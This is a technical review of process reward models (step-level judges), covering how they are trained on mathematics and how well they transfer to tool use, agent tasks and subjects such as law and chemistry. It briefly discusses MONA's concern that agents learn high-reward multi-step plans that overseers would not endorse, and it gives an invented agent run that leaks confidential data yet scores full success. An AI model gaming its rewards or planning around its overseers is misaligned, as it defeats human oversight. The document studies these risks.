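# How well step-level judges trained on mathematics transfer to code, tool use and open-ended agent tasks

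## What step judges are and how their transfer is measured

Large language models usually work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, any of which can be wrong. A step judge is a model that scores or labels the individual steps of another model's work. Researchers call a step judge a process reward model (PRM) when they train it specifically to judge steps and use its scores to choose between solutions or to train the model that writes them (the policy model). An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Most PRMs are trained on solutions to mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and a person can usually tell whether a step is right. Policy models now also write software, call tools such as search engines and databases, and act for dozens of steps in environments that respond to them. Whether a judge trained on algebra can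 tell a good database query from a bad one has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how it is measured.

### Why score steps at all

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, an outcome reward arrives once, at the end. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this as a reward of zero at every point before the last. If an agent takes forty actions and fails, its trajectory (the full record of its reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned) receives a single number, which doesn't identify the action responsible. This is the credit-assignment problem. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI study behind much of the later work on PRMs, that the problem gets worse as tasks get harder. If most attempts at a task contain a mistake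 somewhere, learning that one more attempt failed provides very little information. A step label also shows where the mistake is and how many sound steps came before it.

A solution can also reach the right final answer despite a wrong step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the earliest error in each of 3,400 mathematical solutions. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step for grade-school problems, and 51.8% did in the hardest, Olympiad-level set. An ORM that learns only from final answers treats all of these flawed solutions as correct.

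An agent's mistake can do lasting damage, unlike a bad line of algebra, which a solver can cross out. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot unsend an e-mail. A step judge's verdict also loses most of its value if it arrives after the agent has deleted a file.

An overseer may also want to approve actions one at a time for safety. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry that agents may learn multi-step plans that earn high reward but that no human who understood them would endorse. Their method trains the agent only on the immediate reward for each action plus an approval term, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards, because that would restore the incentive to plan around the overseer. A step judge is an obvious candidate for supplying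 this approval at scale, but the condition rules out several automatic ways of producing step feedback, including some that are common in mathematics.

Step scores do not necessarily work better than outcome scores in practice. Lightman and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on grade-school problems in which step labels and outcome labels led to similar results. They found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems with far more labelling, but left open how far it extends beyond mathematics.

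### One algebra solution, judged

In a problem from the labelling interface of Lightman and colleagues, a fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. The solution below contains a mistake added for illustration.

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
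4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

Step 4 is wrong, because 2 × 7 is 14. Step 5 follows from step 4, and whether it counts as correct is a matter of convention. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the earliest error. Fan and colleagues, who label the steps agents take, count every later step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask.

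The table shows what an ORM and three kinds of step judge might return. All the values are invented.

| Judge | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | Problem and solution | 0.06 |
| Step classifier | Problem and solution, split into steps | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.07, 0.05 |
| Prompted judge | The same, plus written instructions to find the earliest error | A paragraph of criticism, then "step 4" |
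| Reasoning judge | The same, plus a short fixed prompt | A written check of each step up to the error (correct, correct, correct, incorrect), then "No" |

A step classifier is typically a language model whose word-predicting output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a number. In the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the score of step t is

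$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

where x is the problem, s₁ to s_t are the steps so far, f is the trained network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. One pass over the solution yields every score, which makes the method cheap, and no explanation comes with them. To name a first error from such scores one needs a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step below 0.5. For two classifiers with raw scores, the ProcessBench team instead chose whichever threshold worked best on the grade-school problems. That is reasonable enough inside mathematics. Carried over to a new kind of task, a threshold fitted to the old one could make a judge look worse than its ranking of the steps deserves.

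A prompted judge is a general language model that is given instructions for the task but not trained for it. It is flexible but somewhat unreliable. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a few words of the instructions could move the judge's score by 3 to 4 points. Some outputs contained no usable verdict because the model had started solving the problem itself or had repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

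A reasoning judge is a model that its developers have fine-tuned to write this kind of check in a fixed form. Khalifa and colleagues sampled checks from an existing reasoning model, kept 1,000 whose verdicts all matched human step labels, and trained on those. The output is text, but one can still get a number out of it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, read off the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible words at its final verdict,

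$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

and average the result over several sampled checks.

An ORM normally reads every step of a solution, as Lee and colleagues stress. It differs from a step judge in that it learns from one label per solution and returns one score. Written reasoning does not distinguish the two, since Lee and colleagues also train an ORM that writes out a check before its verdict, and *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a PRM that prints "correct" or "incorrect" for each step with no reasoning in between.

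### From step scores to a chosen answer

Judges most often earn their keep by selection. The policy model writes N solutions, S₁ to S_N, and the judge helps to pick one. This first needs an aggregation rule, which turns the step scores of a solution into one number. A common rule is the minimum, on the thought that one bad step spoils an argument:

$$A(S_i) = \min_{t}\, r_{i,t}$$

For the classifier in the table this gives 0.05. Other rules take the mean, the last score or the product. Lightman and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered on competition mathematics, where their PRM reached 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. The choice matters more on long agent runs.

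Best-of-N keeps the solution with the highest aggregate score:

$$S^{*} = \arg\max_{i}\, A(S_i)$$

Majority voting uses no judge and takes the most frequent final answer. Weighted majority voting, in the form that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *VersaPRM*, adds up the judge's scores behind each answer a:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a(S_i) = a]\; A(S_i)$$

Here a(S_i) is the answer solution i reaches, and the indicator is 1 when that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. Setting every A(S_i) to 1 gives plain majority voting.

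An invented example shows how the rules can give different answers. Five solutions to the fraction problem end in 7, 7, 7, 14 and 14, with aggregate scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. Majority voting returns 7. Best-of-N also returns 7, because the judge overrated one wrong solution. The weighted vote returns 14, because the scores for 14 sum to 1.1 and those for 7 sum to 0.9.

The rules also give different results when the judge is useless. If the scores are pure noise, best-of-N amounts to picking a solution at random, which is usually worse than majority voting. If the scores are all equal, weighted voting is the same as majority voting. A gain of zero therefore means different things under the two rules, and weighted voting can make a weak judge look harmless.

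### Four measurements

Pairwise accuracy is the simplest measure. The judge is given the history of a task and two candidate next actions, one right and one wrong, and must pick the right one. Guessing scores 50%. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 such cases, built from the runs of tool-using agents.

Step accuracy is the share of steps on which judge and reference labels agree:

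$$\text{step accuracy} = \frac{\text{steps with matching labels}}{\text{all steps}}$$

Step-level accuracy has no fixed chance level, so it can be misleading. Correct steps tend to outnumber incorrect ones even in failed work. In the training data of Lightman and colleagues, only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly, but 73.1% of the steps are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes trained judges' tendency to approve too many steps partly to this imbalance. The imbalance can also inflate a judge's accuracy at test time. About three quarters of the steps in Fan and colleagues' function-calling subset are correct, based on their published label shares, so a judge that approved every step would score around 75% there. GPT-5.2, prompted as a judge, scored 71.6%.

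First-error accuracy asks whether the judge names the same first wrong step as the reference labels, or agrees that there is none:

$$\text{first-error accuracy} = \frac{\text{trajectories with matching first error}}{\text{all trajectories}}$$

Each trajectory counts once regardless of length, though a random guess is less likely to find the right step in a long one. A judge that never flags an error is scored as correct on every error-free trajectory. Zheng and colleagues guard against this by computing accuracy separately on flawed and flawless solutions and reporting the harmonic mean of the two, called F1. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier that was right on 95.0% of the flawless Olympiad-level solutions but only 4.0% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.7.

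Best-of-N gain is the accuracy of the judge's selections minus that of majority voting over the same samples. It measures usefulness directly, but majority voting is hard to beat. When Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem, majority voting averaged 66.2%, while their first three PRMs scored between 64.4% and 65.5%. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 74.7% of problems, which is the highest score a judge could reach. The measure requires final answers that can be compared and counted, so it works for a question about a date but mostly not for a rewritten code base.

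These measurements can rank the same judges in opposite orders. In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a PRM trained on automatically generated labels beat one trained on human labels in best-of-8, by 65.9% to 64.9%, but was much worse at finding first errors, with an F1 of 40.1 against 56.5. They explain that selection rewards a judge for recognising right answers, even those reached by faulty reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends step-level scores alongside outcome accuracy. Judging accuracy and selection gains seem more closely linked on tool calls, where Li and colleagues found that judges with higher pairwise accuracy brought larger best-of-8 gains, and that those below 50% often made the agent worse.

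### Level and retention

"Does the judge transfer?" can mean two things. One is how well the judge does on the new task, which is its level. The other is how much of its advantage over chance on the old task survives the move, which is its retention:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{new}} - \text{chance}_{\text{new}}}{\text{score}_{\text{old}} - \text{chance}_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that judge A has a pairwise accuracy of 90% on mathematics and 65% on tool calls, while judge B has 70% and 62%. Chance is 50%, so A keeps 15 of its 40 points above chance, or 37.5%, and B keeps 12 of its 20, or 60%. A is the better judge of tool calls, but B keeps a larger share of its skill from mathematics, which the tool-call scores alone would not show.

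Real results show the same pattern, with majority voting rather than chance as the baseline. Zeng and colleagues tested two mathematical PRMs with weighted voting on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained 4.80 points over majority voting in mathematics and 0.71 outside it, a retention of about 15%. Math-Shepherd, an older PRM, gained 1.73 and 0.40, so it retained about 23%, but its gain outside mathematics was still smaller. These ratios are rough because the mathematics set has only 150 questions, so a gain of 1.73 points is two or three questions. Low retention may also mean only that the new task is harder for any judge, so it helps to run an untrained judge on both tasks as well.

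Most studies report only the level of performance in the new domain, without a comparable score on mathematics. Li and colleagues, for instance, report that three mathematical PRMs average between 50.8% and 52.8% accuracy on tool calls, barely above guessing, but they give no pairwise scores on mathematics for comparison. The unfamiliar test format could explain part of the failure.

Differences in model size and base model (the model the developers started from) also often confound the comparisons. The mathematical PRMs in that study have around 7 billion parameters, while the prompted judges that beat them, at 73% to 75%, are large commercial systems such as GPT-5. Prompted open models closer to the PRMs in size scored about the same as they did. Qwen3-4B scored 49.4%, a little below all three PRMs, and Qwen3-8B scored 53.7%, a little above. *ProcessBench* found that existing PRMs do worse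 than the top prompted models, but training did better than prompting when both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The trained step classifier reached an F1 of 56.5, while the prompted version reached 19.9 even with a vote over eight attempts.

Comparisons are much more informative when they hold the base model fixed. Khalifa and colleagues build a step classifier, a prompted judge and a reasoning judge from the same model. Lee and colleagues also use a single base model, to build outcome and step-by-step versions of both classifiers and written checks. The training data can still differ. Khalifa and colleagues trained their classifier on 712,000 step labels and their reasoning judge on about 8,000.

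## What training on mathematics teaches a judge, and what changes in an agent's trajectory

The meaning of a step classifier's score depends on its training labels. Two mathematical PRMs can share a base model and both give the same line of algebra a score of 0.75, but one score may be the probability that the line is correct, while the other may be the probability that a solution continuing from that line ends in the right answer. These probabilities are often close in mathematics, but they differ more easily when the step is a database query.

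### Labels of correctness

Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The labellers knew the final answer but did not see a worked solution, since one might have biased them towards a particular route. They marked a step negative unless it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations that are easy to verify. A step that met these criteria was positive if it also moved the solution forward and neutral if it did not. Read strictly, the criteria make even a step that states a true result negative if it skips too much working.

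The neutral mark let the researchers postpone deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. When they later scored whole solutions, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive. This treats a sound step the same whether or not it helps, so the score measures correctness.

For most of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step, which saved labour and kept the comparison with outcome reward models simple. Zhang and colleagues, who labelled steps automatically, also deleted everything after the first wrong step because they considered its validity irrelevant. That is reasonable for a proof, but a judge trained this way has seen practically no labels on steps that follow a mistake, including steps that repair one.

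A step classifier learns from such labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which Zheng and colleagues give in their survey. Summed over the T steps of a solution, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

where y_t is the label of step t and r_t is the classifier's score. If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. If steps that look alike to the classifier have the label 1 in three cases out of four, the cheapest score for all of them is 0.75. With enough data, then, the classifier approaches the probability of a label of 1 given the text, whatever that label stands for.

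### Monte Carlo labels

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they have a second model, the completer, continue the solution from that step N times, and a program checks the final answers. If M of the N continuations are right, the step gets one of two labels:

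$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } M = 0\end{cases}$$

In the fraction problem from the previous section, suppose the completer continues eight times from the correct line 5x = 2(3x − 7) and reaches 14 six times. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

The 0.75 estimates the chance that one particular policy model succeeds from this line, not the chance that the line is correct. The line is correct, and the two failures come from slips the completer made later. A stronger completer might succeed all eight times from the same line, and a weaker one only twice. The estimate is also rough, since with eight continuations and a true chance of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.15.

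Monte Carlo labels can misstate correctness in both directions. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, show a completer continuing from an obvious error in step 6, correcting it and reaching the right answer, so that the wrong step gets a good label. Hard labels make this more likely. If the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability p, the step counts as good with probability

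$$1-(1-p)^N$$

which is 57% for p = 0.1 and N = 8. This may be why Wang and colleagues found that more continuations did not always help. They labelled 160 grade-school steps by hand, and the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time at N = 4 but less often at larger N. One remedy, in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), is to have a language model read the continuation and relabel the step as incorrect if the continuation repaired a flaw in it.

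The opposite error occurs when a step is right but the completer cannot finish the problem. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels recognised 41.3% of the flawless solutions in one Olympiad-level set, compared with 87.3% for a classifier trained on PRM800K. On grade-school problems, which the completer can usually solve, the Monte Carlo classifier had the higher F1, at 74.0 compared with 68.2.

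The two kinds of score also need to be combined differently. Multiplying probabilities of correctness gives a rough probability that every step is correct. Multiplying chances of success makes little sense, because each already covers the rest of the solution. Three sound steps, each with a 0.75 chance of success, would get a combined score of 0.42 although nothing had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that judges trained on Monte Carlo labels selected solutions best when they used only the last step's score, while judges trained on human labels did better with the product or the minimum.

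Such labels also fail Farquhar and colleagues' condition for safely approving an agent's actions, because they depend on what happens after the step.

### Labels of progress

A chance of success mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. A useless step in an almost finished solution gets a high score, and an excellent step in a poor one gets a low score. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose scoring the change instead. Write s_t for the history before step t, a_t for the step, V(s_t) for the chance of success from that history and Q(s_t, a_t) for the chance once the step has been taken, all under a policy model μ. The progress made by the step is

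$$A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) = Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\mu}(s_t)$$

In the paper's example, a search procedure must choose between a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and one that raises it by 0.20 from a worse position. Ranking by the resulting chance of success keeps the first step, while ranking by progress, the change in that chance, favours the second.

Setlur and colleagues reject correctness as the goal because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer. Their score adds progress to the chance of success. Searching with this combined score was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model (ORM) to choose among finished solutions.

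Progress depends heavily on the choice of μ, which they call the prover. A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost anywhere and a very weak one fails from everywhere, so neither registers progress for good or bad steps. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the original model try K times and keep a correct answer if there is one. Suppose a step raises the original model's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.15. By the same formula as for hard labels, the gain is 0.10 for a single attempt, 0.29 with K = 4 and 0.19 with K = 32. In their search experiments on the smallest model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

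Developers also mix these definitions. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on writing software tests, labels most steps by relative progress. For the first step, or when no continuation from the preceding steps succeeded, it uses an absolute chance of success of at least 0.5 instead. Human checkers corrected 46 of 450 such labels.

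### What changes in a trajectory

Unlike a step in a proof, which is a line of text, a step in an agent's trajectory also includes what the environment returns. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), an action is a complete model response, which may contain reasoning, a tool call or a final answer, and the environment returns an observation after a tool call. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the reasoning, the action and the observation as one unit. Li and colleagues instead have the judge assess the action before any result exists. For an agent, whether an action was worth trying is a different question from whether it went well, though the two hardly differ in algebra.

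Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, describes the difference in terms of transitions, which are known and deterministic in mathematics but unknown and partly random for agents. The change in the chance of success over a whole step then has two parts:

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \underbrace{\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big]}_{\text{choice of action}} + \underbrace{\big[V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{what the environment returned}}$$

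The second part is always zero in a proof, because the next state is just the old text plus the new line. It can be nonzero for an agent, so a judge that scores a step after seeing the observation may reward the step for a lucky result.

An agent's trajectory also omits many of the facts a judge needs. A competent reader can check an algebra solution from the problem and the steps alone, but a judge sees an agent's files and databases only through the observations the agent requested. In a case from Qiu and colleagues, an agent's code was supposed to draw a coloured zone on a map. The interpreter reported that it had saved the picture, but the zone was missing, which is an example of a silent error. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses this partial view by letting the judge itself act in the environment.

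Failed attempts can be useful. An agent that guesses a wrong column name commits a grounding error, but the error message may list the right names. Detours can also be necessary. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to leave a web page to log in before it can comment there. Fan and colleagues use a neutral label to allow for exploration. Unlike the neutral mark in PRM800K, it can apply to a failed attempt.

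Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone, which makes its steps harder to label. Nobody can sample eight continuations from the moment after a real payment, because the environment would have to return to the same state each time. Monte Carlo labels for agents therefore need a simulator or many separate runs. Choudhury runs the agent repeatedly on the same tasks and averages the results of runs that passed through the same state and action. Monte Carlo labels also do not reflect any damage that the success test does not check for.

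Finally, later steps can repair earlier ones. Xi and colleagues point out that an agent that clicks on the wrong link can press the back button. Repair also happens in mathematics, now that models write long solutions in which they reconsider their work. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step after a mistake as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the mistake. Older procedures do not account for such repairs. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) finds the first error by repeatedly halving the solution and checking whether any continuation from the midpoint succeeds. If a mistake is easy to repair, continuations from later points will succeed, and the search will miss it.

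### One task, three scores

In an invented office task, an agent has to email Dana in finance the company's third-quarter sales in euros. The automatic test checks only that Dana receives the right figure. The agent's chance of success is 0.60 before the first step. The table shows its chance after each observation, and progress is the change from the row above.

| Step | Action and observation | Correct? | Chance of success | Progress |
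|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds up the column "revenue". The database returns an error and lists the real columns, including "amount" and "currency". | No | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 2 | Adds up "amount" for the quarter. The database returns a total that mixes euros and dollars. | No | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 3 | Looks up Dana's address. The directory returns it. | Yes | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Checks the currencies, converts the dollars and adds up again. The database returns the right total. | Yes | 0.90 | +0.60 |
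| 5 | Sends Dana the right total but copies in an outside mailing list. The mail program confirms delivery. | No | 1.00 | +0.10 |

Step 1 is wrong as a query, but it shows the agent how the table is organised. Step 3 is correct, but its chance of success is less than half that of step 1 because the wrong total from step 2 carries over. Step 3's progress is zero because this agent would almost certainly have found the address anyway. Step 5 leaks confidential figures but still gets the highest possible chance of success.

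Labelling in the style of PRM800K would stop at step 1, before the bad total, the repair and the leak. Taking the minimum of the correctness scores would also give the whole run a low score because of a harmless guess. Hard Monte Carlo labels would be too lenient. With eight continuations, even step 2 would have a 94% chance of being labelled good, so all five steps would most likely pass.

The progress scores add up to 0.40, the final chance minus the initial one. A run that went straight to the right total and then leaked it would have the same sum. Progress scores help locate the steps that mattered, here 2 and 4, but their sum cannot distinguish a clean run from a messy one.

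Which score to prefer depends on its use. Someone approving actions before they run needs a standard of correctness that includes side effects, or they will approve step 5. The latest chance of success is more informative for choosing among unfinished runs by the same agent. Progress suits training, which aims to reinforce the steps that helped.

### Input shift and label shift

Let x be everything the judge reads and y the label it should give. In an input shift, the judge meets unfamiliar x, but the rule connecting x to y stays the same. In a label shift, the rule itself changes, so the same text deserves a different label. (Statisticians often use "label shift" more narrowly, for a change in how common each label is.)

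Input shift occurs even within mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that their automatically labelled data trained a better judge for competition problems than PRM800K did. They attribute this partly to a mismatch in PRM800K, whose solutions were written by GPT-4, while their judge had to score the work of smaller open models. Their dataset was also four times as large, so the effect of the mismatch alone is unclear. Tool calls and error messages shift the input much further. The failed query in step 1 adds a label shift, because it is wrong under a rule of strict correctness but not under one that rewards exploration.

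More training examples labelled by the same rule can correct only the input shift. The classifier learns the probability of a label of 1 given the text, and more examples make that estimate more accurate. If they include agent runs, the classifier also learns to read tool calls. But if the labels still mark every failed query as wrong, the classifier will learn to reject failed queries more reliably.

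Zhang and colleagues ran a fairly clean test in mathematics of how labels affect a judge. They took 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels and had a language model relabel them for correctness. Training on the new labels instead of the old ones raised the F1 for finding first errors from 40.1 to 46.5. The classifier trained on PRM800K's human labels scored higher still, but its training solutions were also different.

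Further training can even increase the disagreement. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. The ProcessBench labels count a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. At three successive points in training, the judge flagged a step before the reference error in 158, 236 and then 379 solutions. One would expect this increase from a judge that is getting better at applying a different rule, but the training data also changed between the first two points, and nobody has checked the early flags.

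Judges trained on the chance of success should suffer less from label shift, since "likely to end well" means much the same for a proof and a web search. But their labels depend on the policy model. A stronger agent might raise the chance after step 2 from 0.30 to 0.80 without any change in the trajectory. Facts missing from what the judge reads are a separate problem, which neither more text nor new labels will solve. If two runs produce the same text but only one saved the right picture, a judge that reads only that text has to give both the same score.

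Choosing a new labelling rule is not straightforward either. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with human labels less on the process than on the outcome in all three settings, which the paper attributes to process judgments being more subjective. Retraining on agent data usually changes both the text and the labelling rule, so an improvement does not show which of the two had caused the original judge's errors. Separating their effects would require training two judges on the same trajectories, one under each labelling rule.

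## From mathematics to science, law and other written subjects

Moving a judge from mathematics to physics, law or philosophy exams changes the text it judges but little else. The policy model still writes out its reasoning towards a fixed answer, a program can still check that answer, and a step counts as wrong by roughly the same standard as in algebra. Because this is mostly an input shift, with little label shift, these subjects serve as a control. If mathematical PRMs already do poorly here, tool calls and error messages can't be the only reason they do poorly on agent tasks.

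### An early test on exams

Lightman and colleagues tested the judge they had trained on PRM800K on recent American exams. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) papers, which secondary-school students sit for university credit, and the rest came from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. All the exams appeared after the models' pre-training data was collected, so the models could not have memorised them. The judge chose among 100 solutions per question.

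| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On all three AP exams, the PRM did better than majority voting and the ORM did worse. In chemistry and physics together, the PRM's gain over majority voting was 6.7 points, the same as in calculus, so its ability seemed to transfer fully to the two sciences.

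That result gave reasonable but narrow grounds for optimism. A gain of 6.7 points on 105 science questions amounts to seven questions. Much of AP physics and chemistry is also calculation, and Lightman and colleagues call the shift from mathematics modest. Their judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4, which had presumably been trained on a good deal of chemistry before it was trained on any step labels. Most later tests used much smaller judges.

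### Fourteen subjects

Zeng and colleagues tested subjects further from mathematics. They drew 150 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each, then removed 41 duplicates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the solutions. The main results use weighted voting over 16 solutions per question, with each solution's lowest step score as its overall score.

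The table shows majority voting's accuracy and the points each judge added to it. Math-Shepherd was trained on Monte Carlo labels. LlamaPRM800K and the version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM used here were both trained on PRM800K's human labels, but they started from different base models. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K trained further on all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Majority voting | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
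|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| All other subjects | 56.61% | +0.40 | +0.71 | +1.10 | +3.68 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |

The mathematical judges helped somewhat in physics and chemistry and hardly at all in philosophy. In engineering, which is about as quantitative as physics, Math-Shepherd lost 0.60 points. However, one judge's result in one subject is weak evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gain in philosophy amounts to half a question, a fraction that is possible because the figures appear to be averages over several draws of 16 solutions. Averaging reduces chance variation from the solutions but not from the choice of questions. If weighting the votes changes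 whether the answer is right on 15 of 150 questions, the standard error of the gain is about √15/150, or 2.6 points. Samples of this size can't show whether a judge helps more in physics than in chemistry.

Pooling the roughly 1,900 questions outside mathematics reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points, on the same assumption. This rules out an overall gain near 4.80 points on those questions, but can't distinguish a gain of 0.71 from zero. The size of the drop in gain from mathematics to other subjects is less certain, because the gain in mathematics has its own standard error of 2.6 points. All five mathematical judges in the study produced larger gains in mathematics (1.67 to 4.80 points) than elsewhere (0.21 to 1.10), which supports the existence of a drop, although they were all tested on the same questions.

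Outside mathematics, the open-source mathematical PRMs did not beat majority voting in best-of-N selection, where the PRM has to pick a single solution. The small gains in the table don't contradict this, because weighted voting can do well even when the judge is weak.

### Which errors the judges miss

These subjects might be harder to judge, whatever the judge's training. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can help check this because it reports results for both trained and prompted judges on mathematics and on science. Graduates in physics, chemistry, biology and computer science marked the earliest error in about 400 solutions per subject, again to questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives F1 for finding the first error, with ProcessBench as the mathematical test. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is a stronger model related to the Qwen judge above.

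| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 34.6 | 32.5 | 22.9 | 20.1 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 31.0 | 22.4 | 44.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 59.3 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 79.8 | 61.5 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 58.5 |

Every judge scores lower outside mathematics, even those not specially trained on it. Longer solutions may explain some of the drop, since the science solutions average about 13 steps and those in ProcessBench about 7. In physics and chemistry, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B keeps 47% and 44% of its mathematics score, and the prompted Qwen3-8B keeps 52% and 43%, so mathematical training seems to do no particular harm there. In biology and computer science, the trained judge keeps only 31% and 27%, while the prompted one keeps 63% and 60%.

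The kinds of error in each subject suggest an explanation. Miscalculations make up 46.5% of the errors in chemistry and 18.4% in physics, but under 5% in biology and computer science. The most common errors in biology, at 43.5%, are knowledge errors, or false claims about the subject itself. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes logic puzzles, the four best trained judges missed 67.2% of knowledge errors and 54.7% of computational errors. The four best prompted models instead missed more computational errors (36.3%) than knowledge errors (28.9%). The prompted models are much larger than most of the trained judges, which could explain their lower miss rates overall and perhaps their better knowledge.

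A solution may contain a factual error even when its logic is sound. *ContextPRM* (2025) gives the example of a question about which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. The solution falsely states that biotin is a crucial cofactor and correctly infers from this that the answer is biotin, but the right answer is riboflavin. VersaPRM scored the false statement 0.98, even though its training data included health questions.

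### Retraining on many subjects

The obvious fix is to train on the missing subjects, but nobody had collected step labels for them, so Zeng and colleagues produced the labels automatically. They sampled 5,750 further MMLU-Pro questions and generated 16 solutions to each with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing solutions that were too long or had no readable answer left 84,098. They then used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to look for the first bad step in each. This takes one reading per solution, so it needs much less compute than Monte Carlo labelling.

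The labeller had the correct answer and written definitions of good and bad steps. A bad step is incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic or unproductive. A good step is correct, easy to check and sensible in context, even if the approach later fails, and it may correct an earlier mistake. The labeller found no bad step in 36,935 solutions and at least one in 47,163. The researchers discarded everything after the first bad step in a solution.

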